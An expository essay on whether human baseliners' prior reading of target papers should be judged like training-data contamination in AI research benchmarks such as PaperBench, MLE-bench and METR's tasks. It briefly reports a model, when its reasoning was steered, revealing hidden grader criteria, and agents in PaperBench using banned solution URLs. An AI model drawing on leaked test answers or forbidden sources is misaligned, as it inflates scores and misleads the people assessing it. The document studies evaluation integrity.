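# Human researchers' prior reading as a fairness standard for AI research benchmarks

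## Where prior reading enters a comparison between people and AI

A doctoral student in machine learning read a conference paper when it came out. A large language model (a program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of it) had a copy of the same paper in its training data. Testers ask each of them to reproduce the paper's main result from scratch, and the two get similar scores. Many people would mark the model down because it had seen the paper before, but few would do the same to the student. If anything, keeping up with the literature would make the student look like a better hire.

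Whether that difference in treatment is fair depends on the task, the source of the human score and how close the earlier reading came to the answer.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method, both kept fixed so that testers can compare AI systems. Benchmarks of research ability take their tasks from the work of scientists and engineers, such as rebuilding a published experiment or finding a method that beats the best one known. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divides the replication of 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference into 8,316 requirements that a grader can check one at a time.

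A raw score on a research benchmark means little alone. If an agent (a model that writes and runs code unsupervised, often for hours) reduces its prediction error to 0.31 on a chemistry data set, that could be very good or very bad. A human baseline, the score that people reach on the same task, provides a scale for judging it. The people whose attempts set that score are called human baseliners. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets zero at a deliberately weak solution and one at the best expert attempt, so a model scoring 0.5 is halfway between the two. Forecasts can also use these comparisons. In a substitution they call naive, Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast models are gaining on experts into an existing forecast, and its probability of a runaway driven by AI research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%.

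Human scores come from three sources. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that each exists because a person has already done the work. Some benchmark makers recruit people to attempt the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 researchers for eight tasks, with at least two people on each. Others use scores from an old leaderboard. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reused 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and gave an agent a medal whenever its score would have earned one at the time.

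The remaining source is the number that the original authors printed in their paper. Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, built 90 tasks from articles in Nature-family journals and scored agents by their relative gap to the published result:

g = d × (m − m\*) / |m\*|

Here m is the agent's score, m\* is the authors' score, and d is +1 where higher is better and −1 where lower is better. An agent matches the paper when g is zero and beats it when g is positive. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning tasks whose top mark is likewise the best published value.

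The source of the human results determines what the people could have read. The target paper is the publication whose result or method a task asks for or rewards. A recruited baseliner often arrives after the target paper has come out and may know it well. The original authors did their work before the target paper existed. Competition entrants did theirs before the winners explained their methods, so an agent that competes today against a leaderboard from, for example, 2019 can draw on years of later work that no entrant could have read. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that present-day knowledge and tools may make the older competitions easier.

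### What counts as contamination

Prior reading is anything relevant to a task that a person or model took in before attempting it. The usual complaint about prior reading in models is contamination, a term researchers use in at least two ways.

In the older usage, contamination means that test questions or answers got into the training data. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it more carefully as any leak that signals the correct label for at least one test example. They exclude a general grasp of language and any skill at the task that the model picked up from other material.

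In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) find the information-flow view unsatisfying. Developers train models on so much of the internet that the training data will include samples of almost any task, which makes the threshold for contamination unclear. The view also misses cases where a developer chooses between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Dekoninck and colleagues instead define contamination by its outcome, as artificially inflated benchmark performance that does not generalise. Chan and colleagues adopted this definition for their Kaggle tasks.

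The formal version works by prediction. Take the benchmark under suspicion, D, and a similar reference benchmark, R. Run a set of reference models on both. Find the percentile at which the suspect model M falls among them on R, then look up what score that percentile corresponds to on D. The estimated contamination is the amount by which the model's real score exceeds this prediction:

δ = S_D(M) − F_D⁻¹(F_R(S_R(M)))

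S stands for a score, and F for the distribution of the reference models' scores. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which translates to an expected 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, so the excess is 35 percentage points.

The comparison with other models corrects for difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test in which researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Contamination would produce falls like these, but so would slightly harder tasks, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished by the size of the fall alone.

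Dekoninck and colleagues wrote their definition of contamination for models, but it also applies to people. Contamination in this sense is exposure that raises a benchmark score without a matching gain on new tasks. If a student memorizes a past exam and then does badly on a new exam of equal difficulty, her score on the past exam is contaminated. Much prior reading does not meet this definition, as when a student learns a technique from a paper and can then use it elsewhere. The definition is harder to apply to research than to school mathematics, because a school mathematics problem has many similar problems to compare against, while a landmark paper may have none.

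### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge looked up

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and whatever the model retains of a published paper is spread across them. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this parametric knowledge. Non-parametric knowledge is stored explicitly outside the weights, for example on a web page, and the model accesses it directly while it works. The human counterparts are what a researcher remembers and what she looks up.

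*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separates contamination before an evaluation, through training data, from contamination during it, through retrieval. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades the retrieval kind by severity. In the mildest case, an agent's search returns a web address that reveals the benchmark's name. A more severe case is a page that gives the context of the question, which narrows the search. The most severe is a page that contains the answer, which the agent only has to copy.

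Testers can block an agent from looking up a paper, and they can read its logs to see whether it did. They can't block or check what the model learned in training in the same way. Wang and colleagues turned off web search and removed the original method from every task file, but their source papers date from 2022 to 2025, and a model trained on text from those years may still have learned some of their contents. The student presents the same problem, because she still remembers the paper after a tester takes away her laptop.

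### Four levels of exposure

It helps to sort prior reading by how close it comes to the answer, because "had seen the paper" is too coarse a description to base any rule on.

1. General knowledge of the field. The student knows how to train a neural network and when to distrust a suspiciously good result. The model has picked up much the same from textbooks, manuals and forum posts.
2. Related papers or competitions. Someone who has entered three contests on classifying medical images brings habits and tricks to a fourth. Jaffe and Sherburn guarded against the cruder form of this by accepting only tasks on which a solution to a similar problem, carried over naively, would not score well.
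3. The published method for this very task. On Kaggle the winners commonly post an account of their approach once a competition closes. A reader of that account knows what worked, though she still has to build it.
4. The answer itself, such as code, test labels or the marking scheme. Chan and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4, given the first few rows of a well-known Kaggle data set about the passengers of the Titanic, could recite several more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has a stranger case, from a task on musical harmony. When testers steered its reasoning towards listing its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. The instructions it had received contained none of them.

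The numbering ranks closeness to the answer, which can differ from the effect on the score. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small older model, extra training before testing it on summaries and on questions about a text. Training on material of the same type as the test often helped about as much as training on the test set itself, answers included. This is a reason not to assume that closer material always helps more, but it doesn't measure the effect on a modern agent working for a day on a research problem, which is a very different task.

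A given level of exposure to a paper also does not guarantee that the reader retained much of it. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, states that partial earlier exposure to a paper does not imply understanding it, for either a model or a human researcher.

### One paper in three kinds of task

If the student and the model have both read the target paper, how much that reading helps them depends on what the testers ask for.

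In a replication task, everyone is given the paper, so having read it before mainly saves time. Starace and colleagues found that their human baseliners gained points slowly in the first hours, and suggest that they may still have been digesting the paper. Someone who had digested it a year earlier would start a little ahead. Prior exposure to the solution is a separate problem. The original authors' code is online for nearly all the papers in the benchmark, and Starace and colleagues worry that future models may have absorbed it. Even then, the code would be an imperfect guide, since they report that it often fails to reproduce the whole paper.

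Wang and colleagues tested agents with and without the source paper. In the main test, the agent gets the problem and the data and must find its own method. In a separate "reproduce" mode, it also gets the paper and is told to follow it faithfully. With the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the paper, and free to try any method, the same model matched or beat the published score on 33. The comparison is rough, because following a given method and seeking the best score are different tasks, and limits on time and hardware held some runs back. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that reading the method nearly completes the task. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, relies on a similar point, that an agent that saw the source paper in training must still write the code, run it and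 draw conclusions from the results.

Prior reading looks most like cheating when the task is a past competition. The goal is to get a high score on one data set, and the winner's write-up describes how to do that, so it is close to an answer. Other solutions are usually available too. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, counted between 877 and 3,747 public solution notebooks for each of ten Kaggle competitions. *AgentGA* (2026) therefore advises reading scores on such tasks as the performance of a system with whatever public knowledge its model brings along, not as a measure of solving each task from scratch. Copied code is fairly easy to detect, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed strategies are not. People can have the same advantage. Some of the medal-winning notebooks that Bhushan and colleagues studied were written after the competition closed,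 when the full leaderboard and the community's accumulated advice were available. The study groups these late notebooks separately.

An open optimisation problem asks for the best result anyone can get and has no published solution, so a paper is only one source of ideas among many. Jaffe and Sherburn let models use the internet throughout and paid their baseliners to read up on the field beforehand. Lee and colleagues went further with 15 open scientific problems, some of them optimisation tasks. They gave each agent the paper behind the problem, along with its code and data, and allowed internet access because the scientists who proposed the problems knew of no published answer. None of the 135 attempts met all the scientists' conditions.

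So the student and the model can have read the same work and deserve no discount in one test and a heavy discount in another. That leaves two questions. The first is whether the same rule should apply to people and AI systems. On the same-rule position, testers should allow or discount prior reading alike for both. On the stricter-rule position, they should exclude or discount some reading for AI systems that they would allow for a person. The second question is which reliance on published work is legitimate for anyone. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a tester could apply one rule to everyone that is so strict that the student fails it too.

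## What human baseliners had read

The doctoral student in the opening example had read the target paper, but it is much less clear how many real baseliners had. "People have read it too" is a claim about particular people, and the makers of the best-known research benchmarks published little evidence for or against it.

Published evidence indicates that the human baseliners had general knowledge of their field and that many had probably worked on related problems. It is unknown whether PaperBench's baseliners had already read the papers they were asked to replicate. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, keeps most of its tasks private, so its baseliners are unlikely to have seen them before.

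*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. A small head start from prior reading made little difference when models were far behind, but it could decide which side looks stronger when scores are close.

### PaperBench

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and TU Wien. All eight had passed a CV screen and a technical test. The team collected three independent attempts at each of four of the benchmark's 20 papers, so some people must have attempted more than one. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident of replicating.

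Starace and colleagues do not mention in their description of the recruitment whether anyone had already read an assigned paper. A baseliner's confidence about a paper is a poor substitute for that information. A student of reinforcement learning will feel most confident about the reinforcement learning paper, and is also the most likely to have read it when it came out. Earlier reading is even more likely because the conference had selected all 20 papers as spotlights or talks. But people can also feel confident about a paper they have never seen, because its experiments are small or they know the software. It seems reasonable to guess that some of the baseliners already knew their papers, but nobody outside the project can say how many.

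Even a few such readers could matter, because the headline human score uses the best of the three attempts at each paper. If each baseliner had a 30% chance of having read the assigned paper, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the three had read it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The 30% is invented, but for any modest figure the chance for a group of three is well above the chance for one person. The team also graded every attempt after a week and let only the best of the three continue for the rest of a four-week window. If earlier reading helps people start quickly, this rule favours those who had already read the paper.

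On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. The human attempt at the fourth paper stopped at 24 hours. Because o1 dates from 2024, the gap doesn't show how current systems compare with humans. The humans' earlier reading might explain part of the gap.

Having read the target paper beforehand probably made little difference to the human scores. Every baseliner was given the paper and clarifications from its authors, so anyone who had never seen it could catch up by reading it. The best human attempts earned 72.4% of the credit for writing the right code, 20.4% for getting it to run and 8.9% for matching the published results. Knowing the paper well helps most with writing the code, where the baseliners were already doing well. Their slow start is also weak evidence that they didn't know the papers in advance. They trailed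 o1 early on and overtook it only after about 24 hours, which is not what one would expect from people who already knew the method. They could still have read the paper earlier, since a careful person would reread it before starting.

Having already seen the original code would help a baseliner more than having already read the paper. Starace and colleagues banned both people and agents from using that code or any replications posted online. They searched the agents' logs for banned web addresses and gave a zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that had used them. A search like this can't detect whether a baseliner read the code months earlier and remembers how it handled an awkward step.

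Starace and colleagues thought that models of the time had most likely not learned solutions to the tasks, because the papers were so recent. If they were right, any unfair head start in this comparison more likely belonged to the humans than to the models, the opposite of what people usually suspect.

PaperBench compared o1 working alone with people who could consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot whenever they liked. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to implement an unfamiliar loss function benefits from what that model learned in training, without having read any of it herself. A tester who wanted to discount o1's prior reading would have to discount some of the human score for the same reason, and there is no way to work out how much from the published record.

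### Kaggle's leaderboards

Chan and colleagues took their human scores from Kaggle's final leaderboards, which list how well each team did but not what its members had read. An agent earns a bronze medal if its score would have placed it in the top 10% of a competition with at least 1,000 teams, or the top 40% of one with fewer than 250. The person at that threshold could have been a veteran or a talented beginner.

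Some entrants were certainly veterans. Chan and colleagues count nine people who have won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions, and treat a medal in every task of their benchmark as comparable to what the very best competitors achieve over years. The benchmark's 75 tasks fall into 15 categories. If Kaggle has a similar spread, anyone with 75 medals must have won at least five in a single category. These nine people had seen related competitions many times, which is level 2 exposure.

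They are extreme cases, though, and we can only guess whether ordinary medallists have similar experience. It is also a guess that experienced entrants reuse earlier winning solutions. They probably do, since past winners commonly publish their methods and later entrants are free to read them, but Chan and colleagues did not trace where the winning entries got their ideas, and a medal count can't show it.

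The entrants also had more time to read. Competitors often have weeks or months for a single competition, while the agents in the main experiment had 24 hours. Someone who knew nothing about satellite images could spend the first two weeks studying winners' posts from older satellite competitions. This is not prior reading, because it happens after the attempt begins, but it has much the same effect on the score. Chan and colleagues barred their agents from viewing solutions online, so the agents had to rely on what they had retained from training. However, the agents often had newer methods than the entrants.

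Entrants in many live competitions could also submit up to five sets of predictions a day and see how each one scored on a public leaderboard, while the agents could check only whether their file was valid. Chan and colleagues found that some human entries had overfitted to the public leaderboard, doing well there but less well on the data behind the private one. Under the definition used here, this is contamination by the human entrants. Chan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by comparing agents with the private leaderboard.

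Some of the agents also drew on people's experience with Kaggle. A scaffold is the program around a model that prompts it and gives it tools, and the most successful one in the study, AIDE, was built specifically for Kaggle competitions. With AIDE, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. Know-how about competitions can't explain the whole difference, because AIDE also kept prompting the model to improve its work until time ran out, while the other two tended to stop early. Still, anyone who wants to remove the advantage of having entered similar competitions would have to look for it in the scaffold as well as in the model.

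Kaggle entrants had very plausibly read about related competitions, but they had not read the winners' accounts of the competition they were entering, which appeared only after it ended. An AI score that relies on those accounts therefore cannot be defended by saying that the human entrants had read them too.

### METR's experts without context

METR's baseliners are the closest of the three groups to experts who meet a task cold. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use human attempts to set the length of each task, and then work out a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half of the time. They fit this curve to each model's successes and failures:

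p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the typical time that successful people took, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has an even chance of success on a task whose human time t equals its horizon h.

The longer tasks in the study come from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench, which consists of seven eight-hour research engineering problems. METR recruited professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. It recorded their screens and audio on HCAST so that staff could check for cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. It threw out HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools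 but allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores on RE-Bench may be too high as a result.

Kwa and colleagues intend the human times to represent how long a task takes someone who knows the domain but has no task-specific context. They use "context" to mean information that experienced employees would use on a task but that the instructions leave out and most outside experts lack. Their example is a software maintainer who can guess the cause of a bug because she has fixed similar bugs in the same program. Kwa and colleagues do not mention asking baseliners whether they had encountered or read about a similar problem.

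This omission is less serious for most HCAST tasks than it would be for PaperBench. METR withholds most of the tasks to keep them out of training data, which also keeps them from future baseliners, and many are practical jobs with no target paper. The RE-Bench problems are closer to published research. In one, the baseliner must find the best trade-off between model size and training length using only much smaller trial runs. A baseliner who had read the literature on how performance changes with scale would already know which curves to fit.

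Kwa and colleagues measured how much context can speed up work by timing maintainers and outside contractors on five real issues from one of METR's code repositories. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes were usable without changes. On a harder issue, the maintainer finished in 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and produced a fix that still needed changes.

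This measures the effect of familiarity unusually directly, but it covers only five issues and probably overstates the effect of reading a paper, because someone who maintains code knows it far better than someone who has read an article once. If everyone who supplied the human times was k times faster than a newcomer, every time t in the formula is divided by k, and so is the fitted time horizon h. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. If the human times had come from people with a maintainer's advantage on every task, the same successes would give o3 a horizon of between 6 and 22 minutes. On the five issues, the models Kwa and colleagues tested did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

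People also forget what they read long ago. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another. The baseliners had years of experience and had presumably known this information before, so a count of what they had once read would overstate what they could use without looking it up.

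#### Who finishes the long tasks

Prior reading can also affect METR's numbers less visibly, through the choice of which attempts count. The human time for an HCAST task is an average over successful attempts only. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues against trusting these times because baseliners could drop tasks on which they were making no progress and usually had to stop after eight hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up early, and that many failures seemed to come from baseliners who lacked the expertise for the task.

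If people who had seen a similar problem before were more likely to finish, they are overrepresented among the successful attempts. The human time then reflects more preparation than the average recruit had, although METR didn't intend this. Roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks yielded 286 successes that passed METR's checks, so this selection could have had a large effect. It would be strongest on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

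ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much uncertainty about the human times matters. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Prior reading presumably accounts for part of that difference, along with skill and effort. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

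This is because, in the formula, a head start that is the same on every task shifts all the horizons by the same factor and leaves their growth rate unchanged, while one that increases with task length would change the rate. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, but could not test this and asked METR for the data.

AI progress would look slower than it was if the people who did the long tasks were more able, or knew the area better, than those who did the short ones, and nobody noticed. Suppose a model's horizon goes from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours. Measured against that group throughout, the horizon doubled four times, or once every three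 months.

This concern grows as tasks get longer. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The 2025 study paid people for at most eight hours on a task. Few experts will spend several days on one problem, and those who agree to may well already work on something similar.

### Asking the baseliners

Most of this uncertainty exists because benchmark makers did not ask baseliners whether they had read the target paper, a question each could have answered in a minute. Benchmark makers record degrees and years of experience to show that their baseliners are experts. Having read the paper, however, could make a baseliner seem a less fair comparison, and it would not show up on a CV or in a technical test.

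The gap is part of a wider problem with human baselines. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviews 115 baselines and argues that researchers should design them more carefully and report them more fully. Jaffe and Sherburn arranged paid reading for their baseliners, which at least establishes that they had done some.

In a 2025 study of literary style, researchers asked participants directly whether they already knew the text from which the test material came. They found that 8.3% had read it and repeated the analysis without those people, so readers of the study can see how common the exposure was and whether it affected the results.

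That check requires enough participants. If the only PaperBench baseliner who continued past the first week on a paper had already read it, excluding their attempt would leave no full-length human attempt at that paper.

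## How a model's reading differs from a person's, and what it does to scores

A tester can ask a human baseliner whether she had read the target paper. Asking a model is much less useful, because ordinary training keeps no record of which document changed which weights. Models and people also differ in how much they read, how much of it they retain, whether they retain the exact wording, and whether they can tell where an idea came from.

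These differences don't show how prior reading affects benchmark scores, which researchers have studied separately. Exposure helped a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

### How much each reads and how much lasts

Carol Tenopir, an information scientist, has surveyed American academics' reading habits with colleagues for decades. *Scholarly Article Seeking, Reading, and Use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) reports that scientists and social scientists surveyed in 2012 read an average of 264 articles a year. The survey counted an article as read if the person had gone past the abstract into the body, even if they only skimmed it.

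At 264 articles a year, a person would read 7,920 in a thirty-year career. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a public collection that has since gone into the training data of some open models, contains the full text of 8.1 million papers. Reading them all at the same rate would take about 30,700 years, or roughly a thousand careers. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so the 8.1 million is a count of papers available for training, and any particular model may have seen more or fewer.

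The difference in reading volume matters less for a single task than across a whole benchmark. A specialist's 264 articles cluster in her own field, so the target paper could easily be among them. But nobody will have read more than a few of the articles behind 90 tasks from Nature-family journals, while a model could have seen nearly all of them.

People forget much of what they read. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and timed himself relearning them later. Relearning took about a third less time than the original learning after a day, and about a fifth less after a month. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment and found a similar curve. People should retain more of a research paper than of nonsense syllables, because the paper makes sense. Even material Ebbinghaus could no longer recite took him less time to relearn, so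 a baseliner who read a paper two years ago should also relearn it faster when given it again at the start of a replication task.

Models also have limited room. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They tested fairly small models, but if the figure holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes. If an average paper has 40,000 characters, the 8.1 million papers would fill 324 gigabytes, or 32 if compressed tenfold, so this model could not store them all word for word. A model with a trillion weights would have room for 450 gigabytes, but the rest of its training data competes for the same space.

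A model is much more likely to retain a text that occurs often in its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly on the test as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest had only 344 million weights, so the threshold is probably lower in current systems, which are much larger.

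The same unevenness appears in a larger model. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of the first Harry Potter novel. For 42% of the book, it continued a passage correctly for 50 tokens (words or parts of words) at least half of the time. It had memorised very little of most other books they tested. An ordinary conference paper has few copies online, so it is presumably memorised more like an obscure novel than like Harry Potter.

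### Wording, sources and self-report

People forget exact wording within seconds. Jacqueline Sachs (1967) played people recorded passages and tested whether they could spot a change to a sentence they had heard. Once they had heard about 80 more syllables after the sentence, they seldom noticed changes of wording, though they still noticed most changes of meaning.

Models can keep the wording of a text, as they did with Harry Potter. Chan and colleagues may have found another case when they tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on their Kaggle tasks. Google's system kept blocking the model's output after a filter flagged it as recitation, and they had to leave the model out. Such filters can raise false alarms, so this does not prove that Gemini was copying Kaggle solutions.

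Word-for-word memory can also be useless except for reciting. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems or changed the numbers in them, even the heavily contaminated models solved almost none. Recall also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. The code for a research project is much longer than any of these solutions, so a model is less likely to recite all of it correctly.

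People and models are both poor at tracing an idea to its source. In people, mistaking a remembered idea for one's own is called cryptomnesia. Brown and Murphy (1989) had groups of people take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each person later had to list the items they had contributed and then think of new ones. Although they were told to avoid other people's items, between 3% and 9% of the responses were someone else's. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) found that people were more likely to later claim another person's idea if they had spent time working out how to improve it, which researchers spend much of their time doing.

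A baseliner who sincerely reports that she thought of a trick herself may be mistaken. Her report is still useful, because people usually know whether they have read a particular paper, even if they cannot trace every idea to its source. A model can also name a source for an idea, but it generates the reference the same way it generates any other text, and sometimes the source does not exist.

Instead of asking a model what it has read, researchers can search everything it was trained on, which nobody can do for a person. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose developers publish all of it. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic without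 realising this, and has since fixed the error. Even a developer with complete access may not know what its model has read until somebody searches the data. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to rely on indirect tests.

### Having a text and being able to use it

A model may be able to recite a text it trained on without being able to use what the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models*, using invented biographies. A model that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce the biographies but mostly failed to answer simple questions about them, such as where someone was born. When the training data contained several wordings of each biography, the model could answer most of the questions.

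A model can also know a fact but be able to recall it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A research task describes a problem, while a paper is mostly about a solution, so the model has to get from the problem to the method without being given the method's name.

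People have a similar difficulty. Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story in which a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The doctor can use the same idea and aim several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour, but most people did not think of this until the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

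Someone who recalls the right method still has to make it work on the data at hand, so the method's presence in a model's training data is weak evidence that a score is inflated. Experiments that compare scores with more and less exposure provide better evidence.

### MLE-bench's two tests

In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested whether knowledge of old Kaggle competitions was inflating their agents' scores. They first looked for a relationship between how familiar a model was with a competition and how well it did.

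They measured familiarity through prediction. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a document that it saw in training. For a document of n tokens, familiarity is the average probability of the tokens that actually occur:

familiarity = (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. If the tokens in a three-token document have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the document's familiarity is 0.6.

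For each Kaggle competition, MLE-bench measured how familiar the main page and the five most popular discussion posts were to GPT-4o's base model, the version before it is trained to follow instructions. The posts are usually the winners' own accounts of their methods. MLE-bench found no correlation between the average familiarity of these pages and a GPT-4o agent's score, measured on a scale from Kaggle's sample submission to a gold medal.

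In the second test, Chan and colleagues disguised the competitions. They rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any inessential text. If the agent had been recognising competitions and recalling their solutions, this should have lowered its score. They ran the agent ten times on the new descriptions, and it won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% on the originals.

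These results are good evidence that GPT-4o was not reciting solutions to competitions it recognised, but weaker evidence against subtler effects of its prior reading. The standard errors of the two medal rates were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so disguising the competitions could plausibly have lowered the true rate by as much as 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the original score. The rewriting also covered only the descriptions, and some competitions are easy to recognise from their data, such as a folder of whale-tail photographs labelled by individual whale.

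The familiarity test also has problems. A page can be predictable because it uses stock phrases, and the average over a whole page is weak evidence of whether the model retained the one sentence that mattered. Famous competitions may also be harder, which could hide a benefit from knowing them. If reading about all 75 competitions had helped the model equally with each, the correlation would be zero even though every score was inflated. A text can also become familiar without becoming useful. In the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, a single copy of the mathematics test made its text markedly easier for the models to predict but did not improve their scores.

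Both tests could also miss a borrowed strategy. Suppose a winner's post explains that the key was to train on larger images and average five models. An agent that learned this could write entirely new code from a disguised description and still win a medal because of the post. Chan and colleagues also did not guarantee that their findings would hold for later models, which are much better at this benchmark.

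### Copied code and cutoff dates

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, repeated the search for copying with a much stronger agent. The agent ran on the open model GLM 5.2 and won medals in 62.5% of attempts on 30 of the Kaggle competitions. The researchers compared its code with 1,350 solutions that people had posted.

Ordinary similarity scores can miss copying when one file is much longer than the other, because a short copied passage is a small part of the total. Brilliantov and colleagues instead measured containment, the share of the smaller file's code that also appears in the larger one. They flagged a pair of files if its containment and the length of its longest matching passage were both above the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs was flagged.

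That number overstates the size of the test, because most of the pairs compared the agent's code for one competition with a human solution to a different one, where nobody would expect copying. Judging by the counts for a second check, only about 7% of the pairs came from the same competition, but all of those were included and none was flagged. The agent appears to have copied from people far less than they copied from each other, since the top 1% of the agent's pairs began at a containment of 2%, compared with 45% for pairs of human solutions.

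The second check was a looser comparison of what the code does. It turned chunks of each file into lists of numbers that are close together when the chunks are similar. The typical agent solution was about as similar to human solutions as human solutions were to each other, with a median of 0.77 against 0.74 on one measure. The closest matches were again between humans. One would expect these results from an agent that writes its own code, whether it works in the usual Kaggle style or implements winning strategies it had learned.

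One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate recall from rediscovery. In a competition on grading eye disease from photographs, the agent used pseudo-labelling, in which a model's predictions on unlabelled images become extra training data. It did this with two underlying models, and none of the other systems in the comparison did. The paper describes pseudo-labelling both as a technique borrowed from the Kaggle community and as one the agent rediscovered independently. Cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea, would look much the same from outside.

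Brilliantov and colleagues also use the model's behaviour to argue against memorisation. If the model were simply reproducing memorised solutions, it should do nearly as well when it writes one in a single response as when it can explore the data, run code and fix mistakes. It did much worse in a single response. This is evidence against recitation of whole programs, but it doesn't rule out memorisation of the winning strategy, because a model that had memorised only the strategy would still need to run and debug the code.

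Another approach is to compare tasks from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition site. These are optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody knows the best possible answer. If having read about a contest helped, a model should do better on contests from before its cutoff than on later ones. Imajuku and colleagues plotted each model's results by date and saw no notable change at any model's cutoff. An organiser of the contests also read the 12 best AI-written programs and found none that resembled a human entry closely enough to suggest plagiarism.

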